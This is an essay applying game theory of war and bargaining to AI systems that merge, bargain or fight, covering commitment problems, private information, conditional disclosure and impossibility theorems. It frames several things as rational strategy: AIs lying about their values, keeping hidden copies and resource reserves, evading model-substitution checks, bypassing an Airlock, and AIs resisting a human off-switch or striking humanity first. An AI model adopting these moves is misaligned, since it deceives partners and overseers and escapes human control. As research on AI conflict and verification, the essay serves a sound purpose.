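An AI is most vulnerable during the transfer because it loses strength as it hands over resources. Suppose each AI holds 50 units, each side's chance of winning a fight is proportional to the units it holds, and one AI has to transfer first. If it hands over 10 units and the successor stays neutral, its partner's chance of winning rises from 50% to 50/90, or about 56%. If it hands over 40 units at once, that chance rises to 50/60, or about 83%.

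The size of the steps therefore matters. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that bargain over territory, where gaining territory also increases military strength. Fearon proves that they never fight if the odds of winning change smoothly with territory and any division is possible. A jump in the odds can cause war, for example when a concession includes a mountain pass. Powell finds that if war destroys a fraction d of the value, a jump ensures war only if it is at least d/(1 − d), which is again 25 points if war destroys 20%. The 40-unit transfer exceeds this threshold, and the 10-unit transfer is well below it.

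Small steps make war less likely, but they don't protect the terms of the deal. In Fearon's model, when a little more territory greatly improves a state's odds of winning a war, the state that starts out larger can take one slice after another until the smaller one has almost nothing left, because no single slice is worth a war to the smaller state. An AI that transfers first could be treated the same way. Its partner could, without attacking, ask for slightly better merger weights before making its own transfer, then ask again at the next step.

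Supporters of merging have proposed a way to protect whichever AI transfers first. The AIs program the successor to pursue their combined goals only if both transfer. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that AI would. In the example, if the second AI failed to transfer, the 10 units held by the successor would fight on the first AI's side. The second AI's chance would return to 50/100, so the first would lose nothing by going first.

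Equal transfers would also make the successor strong fairly soon. Once each AI has handed over a third of its resources, the successor holds as much as either AI has left. Once each has handed over half, the successor holds as much as both have left combined. An AI that stops transferring after that point probably could not defeat the successor, although it might keep what it has left.

Both safeguards apply only to assets that can be transferred. An AI may have legal permissions, agreements with third parties or secret access to its partner's systems, and some of these can't be transferred in stages, or at all. The successor must also decide when each AI has handed over everything. If it is too strict, a minor dispute could make it abandon the combined goals and side with one founder. If it is too lenient, an AI could hold back assets and still get its full share. Before the transfer starts,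 the successor must already contain enough of each AI's goals and strategy to act for it, so both AIs have to disclose these to a machine that neither yet controls alone.

Making shutdown the last step of a merger limits the damage from an AI that secretly survives, because by then it should have little left to fight with. A hidden copy with a hidden reserve of resources would be more dangerous, especially if it knew the weaknesses of the successor it had helped to design. The other AI's protection depends on whether it can detect such a copy.

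### Refusing one deal because of the next

A party can also lose leverage without any transfer of weapons or threat of war. The economists Busch and Muthoo (2025), in *Power and Inefficient Institutions*, argue that inefficient arrangements survive, even when everyone could gain from replacing them, because an improvement on one issue can weaken a party on another.

Their main example is land in poor villages. Small farms there tend to be more productive than large ones, so dividing up the large estates would raise output. But it would also weaken the landlords' bargaining position when they hire villagers and lend to them. The villagers can't commit to not using their stronger position, and they are too poor to compensate the landlords in advance, so the landlords keep the land.

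Busch and Muthoo model two players who can negotiate first over issue X and then over issue Y. The players divide the gains on each issue equally, but an agreement on X may change what each would get on Y if the second negotiation failed. Busch and Muthoo show when one player refuses to start negotiating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AIs consider pooling their research while continuing to compete for computing power. The research is currently worth 12 to the stronger AI and 3 to the weaker one, and would be worth 20 in total if pooled. Computing power is worth 70 to the stronger AI and 15 to the weaker one, and an agreement about it would raise its total value to 100. The stronger AI now has 82 and the weaker one has 18. If pooling research removes the stronger AI's technical lead, the two will split the 100 from computing power equally. Even if the stronger AI gets all 20 from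 the research, it ends up with 20 + 50 = 70, which is less than its current 82. It therefore refuses, although the deal would raise the combined total from 100 to 120.

A payment between 12 and 32 from the weaker AI would make both AIs better off, but it must come before the research deal, and the weaker AI may not have enough to pay. A promise to pay later has the same problem as the villagers' promise to the landlords.

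Busch and Muthoo conclude that inefficient arrangements are most likely to persist when bargaining power is very unequal, either before or after the change. Larger gains make agreement easier. If the pooled research were worth 35, the stronger AI could get up to 85 and would have a reason to negotiate. They also describe a similar case, in which a firm with lower costs refuses a joint research venture because it would have to share its advantage with a competitor.

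A complete merger avoids this objection because it settles every issue at once, leaving the founders nothing to bargain over later. The objection does apply to limited arrangements, such as shared research, a common data centre or a joint defence, which cautious AIs would probably want to try before an irreversible merger. A strong AI may therefore block the steps that would have built enough trust to merge.

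### Shifting power between AIs and humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the commitment problem to a possible conflict between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own and roughly human-level power. He expects the AIs to grow stronger relative to humanity because more data and computing power improve AI systems fairly predictably, some abilities appear suddenly as systems grow, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement. Humans would then have little reason to trust an AI to keep a bargain it made while weaker, and might attack before the balance of power shifted. The AIs might anticipate this and attack first.

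Some likely disputes would be about power itself. AIs may want the right to improve themselves, and humans may want an off-switch. If either side concedes, it weakens its position in every later negotiation. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing a limited improvement would also allow a limited shift in power.

Fearon's result on territory suggests that this is too pessimistic for small steps, since gradual concessions don't have to lead to war when the odds of winning change smoothly. The danger is greater if abilities arrive in jumps, as Goldstein expects, and even a smooth series of concessions could leave humans with very little. Goldstein proposes, among other remedies, capping increases in AI capabilities, which would limit the shift in power before anyone has to bargain over it.

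A complete merger suits a conflict between humans and AIs much less well than one between AIs. Humans could receive some weight in a successor's goals, but they would still exist after the handover and would have no independent way to defend their interests.

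## Private information about strength and values

In the previous section each AI knew how strong the other was, and deals failed because nothing would enforce them. A merger can also fail when agreements are perfectly binding, because one party knows something that the other can't observe. An AI may know better than its partner how many copies of itself are running, what attacks it has prepared, how much damage it would tolerate or what it wants. Fearon treats such private information as one of the two main reasons rational states fight.

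Two states that are dividing $100, and would each lose $20 by fighting, can't settle if each is certain of victory, because each expects $80 from war. But rational parties with the same evidence should agree on the odds, so at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. They could pool what they know, agree on the odds and settle, so private information alone doesn't explain war. Fearon adds that each side also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to hide what it knows or lie about it.

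### The risk of a low offer

Suppose B proposes a merger to A. Control of everything the two AIs own is worth 1 to each of them. B offers to devote a share of what they own to A's goals, using whatever merger weights or lottery would produce that share, and A either accepts or fights. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A would win with probability 0.4 if weak or 0.8 if strong, and only A knows which it is. A weak A expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting and a strong A expects 0.7, so the only offers worth considering are 0.3 and 0.7. In the table, q is the probability that A is strong.

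| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A accepts, B gets 0.3 | A accepts, B gets 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | A accepts, B gets 0.7 | A fights, B gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.6q |

The low offer is better for B when 0.7 − 0.6q > 0.3, that is, when q is below 2/3. If the two types are equally likely, B expects 0.4 from the low offer and makes it, although half the time it leads to a fight that destroys a fifth of the prize. Neither side has made a mistake, because the low offer is B's better choice on average and a strong A is right to refuse 0.3.

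More generally, B gambles when

q < g / (g + c)

where g is the gap between the two possible odds and c is the combined cost of fighting. Here that is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2). If fighting cost each side only 0.01, B would make the low offer whenever q was below about 95%. If it cost each side 0.3, the limit would be 40%. Cheap conflict makes the gamble more attractive, and so does greater uncertainty about the partner.

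If B took a refusal of 0.3 as a sign that A is strong and raised its offer to 0.7, a weak A would refuse 0.3 too. A weak A would accept 0.3 at once only if waiting one round reduced the value of the 0.7 offer by more than 57%, and AIs that exchange offers quickly lose almost nothing by waiting. B can get a weak A to accept the low offer only if refusing it carries a real risk of conflict.

### Why A cannot simply tell the truth

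B has no reason to believe A when A says it is strong. If B did believe it and raised its offer from 0.3 to 0.7, a weak A would say the same thing. Fearon proves this for a model in which the informed side can say anything it likes before the other side makes a demand. Unless the other side chooses its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the message does not change the risk of war.

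In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia's warnings had little effect.

A claim of strength becomes informative when making it involves a loss that a weak party would not accept. In the example, a weak A would gain 0.4 by passing as strong, so a convincing signal has to reduce a weak A's payoff by at least that much. A strong A gets 0.7 whether B believes it or fights it, so it has no reason to accept a loss from signalling unless it also expects a share of the surplus. The signals that states use, such as mobilising troops, are often convincing because they raise the risk of war, which a strong state fears less. Fearon notes that war itself can serve as a signal. A rising state may fight to show that others underrate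 it, and a small nation may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. An AI with several possible partners could have similar reasons to refuse the first one.

It is less clear how often secrets about strength cause wars. Fearon points out that if they regularly did, leaders who met unexpected resistance should have lowered their estimates of their chances of winning. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their view of how willing an opponent was to fight. He suggests that leaders' limited ability to analyse a complicated war may matter more than secrets. This could also apply to AIs, at least early on. Their capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war with them, so two AIs could disagree about their odds of winning without either hiding anything.

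### Hidden strength, hidden costs and hidden values

The effect of private information on bargaining depends on what is hidden. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, compare uncertainty about the cost of war with uncertainty about who would win, and find that hidden costs are much less of an obstacle to a peaceful settlement.

Suppose that A and B have an even chance of winning a conflict over a prize worth 1, and both know this. Fighting would cost B 0.1 and would cost A either 0.05 or 0.3, but only A knows which. If an arbitrator proposes an even split, both accept, because A expects at most 0.45 from fighting and B expects 0.4. The split is the same whatever A's cost is. Fey and Ramsay show that in any arrangement that always keeps the peace, the terms a party gets can't depend, on average, on its private cost. A party with a lower cost of fighting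 can therefore get better terms only where there is some risk of war. Peace also requires the parties to agree to such an arrangement. If B could make one final offer instead, it would offer A 0.2 whenever it thought A was less than 62.5% likely to have the low cost, and the two would fight if A did have it.

Hidden strength is harder to ignore, because A's strength also determines what B would get by fighting. In the first example, a fixed settlement must give A 0.7 to satisfy the strong type, which leaves B with 0.3. B's expected payoff from fighting is 0.5 − 0.4q, which is more than 0.3 if q is below a half. In that case, no fixed settlement satisfies both sides. Fey and Ramsay prove that no other procedure based on voluntary agreement guarantees peace in such cases.

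An AI can hide how much it cares about winning, and it can also hide what it wants. Hiding how much it cares is like hiding how much a fight would hurt it, because if it values the prize twice as highly, the same damage matters half as much by comparison. Hiding what it wants is a problem in a merger even if nobody would ever fight, because the successor needs to know both sets of goals to combine them well.

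Suppose two AIs, A and B, merge to develop two regions of space, X and Y. A values X at 60 and Y at 40, while B values X at 80 and Y at 20. The successor assigns each region to the AI that reports the higher value for it, then transfers part of one region until the two AIs' reported totals are equal. A considers reporting 75 for X and 25 for Y, and B considers reporting 65 for X and 35 for Y.

| Reports | A's true payoff | B's true payoff |
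|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 57 | 57 |
| Only A lies | 61 | 52 |
| Only B lies | 52 | 64 |
| Both lie | 43 | 43 |

Each AI gains by lying to an honest partner. If both lie, the successor gives most of X to A and all of Y to B, which is the wrong way round. Lying about values has a drawback that lying about strength lacks, because the successor acts on the false values after the merger. This limits how far an AI would want to exaggerate, but it doesn't make honesty its best strategy.

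### Secrets that lose their value when revealed

Sometimes a strong party has no safe way to prove its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, almost all historians who have studied the case closely think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing Japan's plan of attack might have ruined it.

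An AI would face the same difficulty if its advantage were a flaw it had found in its rival's software. Suppose the flaw raises A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8. If A demonstrates the flaw, B repairs it, A's chance falls back to 0.4, and B offers 0.3. A does better to say nothing, but then B can't tell a strong A from a weak one.

Proving strength can also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that doesn't know whether its neighbour's army is strong, or which of two places is the neighbour's weak point. The country would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it won't attack the weak point if it has to guess. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also discover the weak point's location. If the country thinks a strong army sufficiently unlikely,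 it makes a low offer and a strong neighbour goes to war, even though the neighbour could have proved its strength. With the earlier numbers, suppose an attack on A's weak point would reduce A's payoff by 0.25. A strong A that let in inspectors and received a share of 0.8 would end up with 0.55, which is less than the 0.7 it expects from fighting.

### When silence gives a party away

Advanced AIs might be able to prove far more about themselves than states can. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes AIs that make copies of themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until satisfied. If this works, even an AI that would prefer to keep its information private may have to disclose it.

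Suppose that A's payoff from conflict is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, with equal probability, and that A can prove the true figure without reducing its payoff. B offers A that figure if A proves it, and otherwise offers the average for all the types that would stay silent. If no type disclosed its figure, B would offer 0.5, so an A with 0.8 would prove its figure. The average for the remaining types is 0.4, so an A with 0.6 would prove its figure too. That lowers the average to 0.3, so an A with 0.4 would do the same. Only an A with 0.2 would stay silent, so B can infer its figure. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both described it in 1981.

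Unravelling can stop partway if proof is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which models company managers who can disclose what they know, shows that full disclosure is possible if and only if no manager who pays the cost ends up worse off than one whom investors assume to have the worst news. In the example, the three stronger types can all disclose if proof costs no more than 0.2. Even then, other equilibria may exist. If proof costs 0.15 and B expects the two weakest types to stay silent, it offers a silent A 0.3. An A with 0.4 would be left with 0.25 after proving it, so it stays silent.

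It can also stop if B isn't sure that A can prove anything. Suppose that half of all AIs, whatever their strength, have no way of proving it. If A stays silent, B then infers an average payoff of about 0.43 rather than 0.2. An A with 0.4 therefore does better by staying silent, since B can't distinguish it from the AIs that can't prove their strength. Early AI systems seem likely to have this difficulty with proof, since even their developers struggle to measure their abilities.

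A party may gain nothing by revealing its strength. In the original example, B responds to proof of strength by offering 0.7, which is what a strong A expects from fighting. If q is above 2/3, B offers 0.7 without proof, and a weak A would lose 0.4 by revealing its weakness. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses cases like this, in which the uninformed side would use what it learned to offer the informed side only the least it would accept. In some equilibria, having evidence to show can then leave the informed side worse off than having none.

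The last obstacle is that a proof of strength can reveal too much, as in the weak point example. Clifton notes that unravelling works in that case if the country can prove its strength without revealing the weak point's location, though this may be difficult.

### Disclosing on a condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting each party make disclosure depend on what the other has committed to. In their games, each player learns its private information, called its type, and then chooses a device to act for it. The device determines which other players see the player's type, and then what action to take. Both decisions can depend on the devices the other players have chosen.

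In the weak-point example, A's device could reveal everything to B if B's device will leave the weak point alone and accept a division that matches the true odds, and otherwise reveal nothing and fight. Under the deal, a strong A gets 0.8 and a weak A gets 0.4, each 0.1 more than from fighting. B expects 0.6 − 0.4q, also 0.1 more than from fighting. B learns the true odds, which it needs to agree to the division, but can't exploit the weak point.

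Their theorem covers every feasible set of payoffs in which each type of each player gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it and kept their own secrets from it. For any such payoffs, there are devices that produce them in equilibrium. This includes efficient outcomes. The conditions are demanding:

- Before learning their types, the players agree on how likely each type is.
- Each player can prove its exact type, and nobody can fake a proof.
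- The devices are binding, and every device can respond to the others.
- The players share a source of random numbers, so that they can coordinate any lottery.

Because the devices act on proven types, a player can't gain by lying about its type. The theorems that rule out efficient bargaining under private information assume that players can gain by lying. The devices also don't need a mediator.

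The theorem doesn't determine which efficient agreement the players reach. B would prefer devices that give A only 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, which would leave B with 0.7 − 0.4q. That is more than B expects from the low offer for any q above zero. If the division instead matches each side's odds of winning, B does worse than with the low offer when q is below a half. B accepts this division only because A's device would fight if B refused, even when A is weak. Both agreements are equilibria, and if the AIs commit to different ones, they may end up fighting.

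In the theorem, a device cooperates only with the exact devices it expects, so even a small difference in code would count as a betrayal. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that runs other programs to see whether they would disclose and cooperate with it, and punishes them if not. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each has a small probability ε of cooperating unconditionally, which eventually ends the chain. A cheater can exploit this, but if ε is 1%, it gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. The program also gets no information about how deep in the chain of simulations it is, because otherwise it could cooperate when simulated and cheat in reality.

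Sharing source code may also expose private information to the reader. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the AIs in a secure box, where they read each other's full code and report only the agreed information. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

### What could still prevent disclosure

In a sequence of posts on conflict between advanced AIs, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, ask when such conflicts would happen despite great capabilities. Clifton's post in the sequence argues that agents who maximise expected utility reach outcomes that are worse for all of them for only three main reasons:

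- They have private information that they can't disclose or have no incentive to disclose.
- They can't commit to a peaceful settlement.
- They miscoordinate, for example by committing to incompatible demands.

He adds some cases he considers implausible. The parties might be unable to divide the prize or draw lots for it, might settle on an equilibrium that is bad for all of them, or might fear that the other side punishes cooperation itself. The list leaves out agents that don't mind conflict, such as one that values harming its rival, because at least one party then prefers fighting to any settlement.

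An AI may have good reasons not to disclose its private information unconditionally. But DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an efficient equilibrium always exists if conditional disclosure is possible. Clifton concludes that when AIs fail to disclose conditionally, it must be because doing so is infeasible, and he gives three reasons why it might be.

Competition may leave an AI no time to prove its strength. If others can't read it, it might have to design a more transparent successor first, and its rivals could get ahead while it did so. In the example, a strong A would gain 0.1 from proving its strength if it then split the surplus evenly with B. If redesigning itself lowered A's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, A would do better to stay opaque.

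AI systems may also develop the necessary skills late. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine an opponent's workings or design a successor, in which case they would be little better than humans at solving these problems. Clifton also raises the possibility that computational limits are permanent. If the only way to learn how willing a vast AI civilisation is to fight is to simulate it in many hypothetical situations, disclosure might require too much computation however capable the systems are.

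A reader of the post asked how an AI would know that the copy it had received was genuine. A co-author agreed that this was an important question and knew of no paper explaining how an agent could get enough evidence that it had the other's actual code. The co-author added that advanced AIs might find a way to verify copies that humans can't foresee, but might equally find new ways to deceive one another. Other readers pointed out that a simulated AI might realise it was in a simulation and lie. Even direct access to the machine an AI is communicating from would not rule out a more powerful original elsewhere, or copies programmed to wake up on a certain date. Opening itself to inspection could also be dangerous for an AI that has no other copies.

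Reading an AI's code may show what it wants and what it has committed to, but its strength also depends on computers, weapons and other copies. An AI can prove it is strong by showing some of these resources, but a merger partner also needs to know that it has no others, such as a hidden reserve that would survive the handover, and that is much harder to show. Being able to read an opponent can also do harm. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports earlier work in which simulating another agent helped when distrust was the only barrier to cooperation, but could also leave the parties worse off by making new threats possible.

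### Verification between AI agents

Researchers have since partly answered the question of copies, mostly for commercial software agents. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) treats an agent's program as its identity. The agent publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the program and attaches to its output a proof that a program with this fingerprint produced it. The proof can keep some of the inputs secret. If anyone alters the program, its fingerprint changes and the proof fails. This would show B which program answered its questions, but not whether that program controls A's resources.

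*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) uses a simpler test for detecting a substituted model. A checker reruns recorded inputs on the model the agent claims to use and compares the results with the recorded outputs. Outputs from different models matched in only about 6% of characters, so a substitute is very unlikely to pass repeated checks. The method depends on authentic records, and an AI could evade it by using the declared model only in the conversations it records.

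Other tools could help an AI prove one fact without revealing other private information. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cryptographic certificates that let an agent show, for example, that it has sufficient funds without disclosing its balance. An AI might prove in the same way that it owns a certain amount of computing power. The method suits quantities that a third party can measure or certify, so it would not work for the likely effect of a secret weapon.

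Conditional disclosure also requires that B not exploit what it learns. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent must attach to each action a proof that the action complies with its contract, and a small program called the Airlock blocks any action whose proof fails. The paper's example is a travel agent that may spend no more than 2,000 and may disclose its client's details only to the consulate. The parties must trust the proof checker, the Airlock software and its description of the outside world, but they don't have to trust the agent or each other. An AI that owned its own machines could bypass the Airlock.

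The closest existing equivalent to DiGiovanni and Clifton's box is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that outsiders can't read or alter and that can prove which code it is running. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes that AIs negotiate inside such hardware and commit to forgetting what they have seen. A could show its secret weapon to an instance of B, which would either agree on terms or delete the information, so B couldn't use it to defend itself. Schlegel and Sun point out that attackers have extracted secrets from these environments by observing timing, memory access and other side effects of computation. An AI could also keep hidden copies of what it learned unless the hardware prevented it. Two AIs on the brink of war would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

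The parties must also be able to read each other's devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that independently trained neural networks may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical. Shared standards could help with part of this. One such standard, ERC-8004, provides public registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and checks of their work (*Web3 x AI Agents*, 2025). These registries can record that a check took place, but they can't make a network's values readable.

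Current language models rarely lie outright about their private information, but they often withhold it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied buyers whose type the seller couldn't see. The buyers were truthful about their type in about half of their messages, posed as the other type in 1% to 4%, and otherwise avoided the subject. These rates are rough because a language model classified the messages and no human coders validated the classifications.

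More disclosure doesn't always help AI agents reach good deals. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), models that negotiated directly often did better with a rough idea of each other's preferences than with exact knowledge. With exact knowledge, GPT-5.1 waited until the fifth of six messages to make its last possible offer in 56.7% of negotiations with itself, compared with 16.7% with a rough idea. Exact knowledge was more useful when the agents had many possible trades to search through. It also led to nearly optimal results when a mediator used it to choose the deal with the largest total gain that both sides would accept.

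## Impossibility theorems for efficient bargaining

When AIs can't prove what they know, each may gain by misstating its position in bargaining. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that even in the sale of one object, no voluntary procedure can both make honesty the best policy and complete every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

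A seller owns a single object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to it and treats the other's value as a random draw from a known range. The two draws are independent, any value in either range is possible, and both parties care only about their average gain in money. An ideal procedure would meet four requirements:

- **Honesty.** Each party does best on average by reporting its true value, if it expects the other to do the same.
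- **Voluntary participation.** Whatever its value, each party expects to do at least as well as it would without trading.
- **No subsidy.** The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
- **Efficiency.** The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and never when the seller does.

The theorem is that no procedure meets all four requirements if the two ranges overlap by more than a single point, so that either party might value the object more.

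The theorem also covers negotiators who bluff, despite its honesty requirement, because any bargaining game has an equivalent in which both parties report their values honestly. Imagine a machine that collects both parties' values in confidence and then plays the game for them, using the strategies they would have used. If a party could gain by lying to the machine, it could also have gained by playing the original game differently. This result, called the revelation principle, extends the theorem to haggling, auctions, arbitration and any procedure invented in the future.

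An example shows why the requirements clash. Suppose each side's value can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the seller's is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.8. The two will report honestly and trade efficiently if the buyer pays the value the seller reports and the seller receives the value the buyer reports. Lying can't get either of them a better price, and can only make them miss a good deal or end up with a bad one. But the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8, so somebody else must supply the remaining 0.5. The trade creates a gain of 0.5, and the rule gives that much to each of them. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that every other voluntary and efficient procedure needs at least as large a subsidy on average.

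Giving up voluntary participation would solve the problem. The economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already designed efficient procedures that lead parties to report their values honestly and need no outside subsidy, but a party that knows its own value may expect to lose by taking part.

### How much the best procedure loses

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The buyer then values the object more half the time, and the average gain from efficient trade, counting the cases without trade as 0, is 1/6. The smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is also 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to put in as much as the trade creates.

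Without a subsidy, the best procedure transfers the object only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A gap of size d has probability density 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1. This is 9/64, or about 84% of the 1/6 that fully efficient trade would give.

| Procedure | Chance of trade | Average gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
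| Trade whenever the buyer values the object more | 50% | 0.167 | 100% |
| Best voluntary procedure without a subsidy | 28% | 0.141 | 84% |
| Procedure run by a broker for maximum profit | 12.5% | 0.083 | 50% |

The best voluntary procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, the ones with the smallest gains. The broker's procedure trades only when the gap between the two sides' valuations is at least 1/2, and the broker keeps half of the gains from those trades. Two AIs that hired a profit-seeking intermediary to arrange a merger could therefore do worse than two that bargained directly.

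A simple procedure reaches the 84%. Buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Each shades their price in their own favor. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game, a seller with value v asks for (2/3)v + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers (2/3)v + 1/12. A seller with value 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with value 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. Reaching 84% depends on the values being evenly spread. *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) shows that for most other beliefs about the other side, the equilibria of such games fall short of the best a procedure could do.

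### Who is the buyer in a merger?

Suppose AI A is considering whether to hand its resources to a successor designed with AI B. A is the seller, and its value is what it could achieve by keeping control of those resources. B is the buyer, and its value is what the resources would add to its goals under the successor's control. The price is whatever B concedes in return, such as a larger share of the joint resources for A's goals. If A values its independence at 0.5 and B values A's resources at 0.7, both could gain from merging. But with evenly spread values, the best procedure would leave them separate, because the gap is less than 1/4.

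The theorem applies only if the ranges overlap, which means there must be some chance that the merger is a bad idea. If A's value never exceeds 0.4 and B's is never below 0.6, both will always accept a fixed price of 0.5, so neither has a reason to lie. Someone who thinks the savings from merging are always large can therefore accept the theorem and still expect the merger. Overlap is more plausible if the savings are modest, or if building and checking the successor takes a lot of resources.

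The theorem also requires every value within the buyer's and seller's ranges to be possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and the buyer's is equally likely to be 0 or 3. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both agree is then voluntary and efficient, and neither side has a reason to lie. If every value in the two ranges has even a small probability density, the theorem applies and no trading rule can achieve all of this without an outside subsidy.

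Merging AIs would probably compensate each other with shares of future resources rather than money, and each extra unit of those resources may be worth less to them than the one before. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility depends on parties valuing money at a constant rate. Two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if the value they place on the object depends strongly enough on how rich they are. An AI with sharply diminishing returns could meet one of these conditions, while one that values every extra galaxy equally would be close to the theorem's assumptions.

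Finally, everyone in a sale knows who is selling. But when two AIs of similar strength pool everything, each is partly a buyer and partly a seller, which makes a large difference.

### Why shared ownership helps

*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who each own a share of an asset and want to give it to whoever values it most and compensate the others. The partners' values are private and drawn independently from the same distribution. A voluntary, efficient procedure in which partners report their values honestly and no subsidy is needed always exists if the shares are equal, but never if one partner owns everything.

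A sole owner knows that it will be the seller, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much it values the asset, while the buyer has a reason to understate its own valuation. A partner with half the asset doesn't know whether it will buy or sell. If it exaggerates, it may have to buy at an inflated price, and if it understates, it may have to sell too cheaply.

With two partners whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, efficient dissolution is possible if

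r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3

where r₁ and r₂ are their shares. The larger share can then be as much as 79%. With twenty partners, the largest can be 82%. The shares don't have to be close to equal, then, at least for this distribution.

Cramton and colleagues also describe an auction that achieves the result. With two equal partners, the higher bidder gets the asset and pays the other the difference between their bids. In equilibrium, a partner with value v bids v²/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.4, the bids are 0.32 and 0.08, so the first partner pays the second 0.24. The first ends up with 0.56, compared with 0.40 for its half share, and the second ends up with 0.24, compared with 0.20.

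If the values are 0.5 and 0.4, the losing partner receives only 0.045 for a half share worth 0.20 to it. Each partner gains on average by entering the auction, but it may want to withdraw once it sees the result. Two AIs could therefore rely on this auction only if they were bound by its outcome.

"Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently" recommends such auctions over lotteries, because a lottery leaves one party as sole owner, which is the worst starting point for any later resale. Some proponents of merging would use a lottery to choose the successor's goals. Two AIs with similar prospects in a conflict hold something like equal shares in the outcome, so they might do better to bid for control of the successor. They would have to bid something both value, such as the use of computing power before the merger. Two AIs that care only about the distant future of the universe may have nothing to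 bid with.

Equal shares help less when one party's information affects what the asset is worth to the other. Moldovanu's survey of such cases, *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, reports that asymmetric information then becomes a major obstacle, whereas with purely private values the main obstacle is unequal ownership. AIs that hide their strength are in this situation, because A's strength also determines B's prospects.

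### More parties with a veto

Private information is a much greater obstacle to efficient bargaining when many parties must agree. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) consider a proposal that needs everyone's agreement, when each party alone knows how much it would gain or lose. They prove that, under very mild conditions and with independent private information, the probability that the parties approve an efficient proposal falls to zero as their number grows. They also give an example where this happens even though everyone knows the proposal is efficient.

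Suppose that merging creates a benefit of 0.7 for each AI, which the group can distribute as it likes. Each AI also loses something by giving up its independence. Only that AI knows the size of its loss, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The merger benefits the group if the average loss is less than 0.7, which becomes almost certain as the group grows.

| Number of AIs | Merger would benefit the group | Merger happens under the best procedure |
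|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 55% |
| 5 | 94% | 30% |
| 10 | 99% | 13% |

The last column comes from applying Myerson and Satterthwaite's method. An AI with a small loss can pose as one with a large loss, so a procedure that gets AIs to report honestly has to pay each one, on average, twice what it loses. (The factor of two is specific to losses spread evenly from 0.) The 0.7 per AI can cover these payments only if losses average no more than 0.35 over all the mergers that go ahead. In a large group the average loss is nearly always close to 0.5, so few mergers go ahead. Offering every AI 0.7 would be even worse, because ten AIs would all accept only 3% of the time.

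In a large group, one AI's claim also has little effect on whether the merger happens, so it risks little by exaggerating. This differs from the holdout discussed earlier, in which an AI refuses so that it can sign last. Here the merger would usually fail even if all the AIs answered simultaneously.

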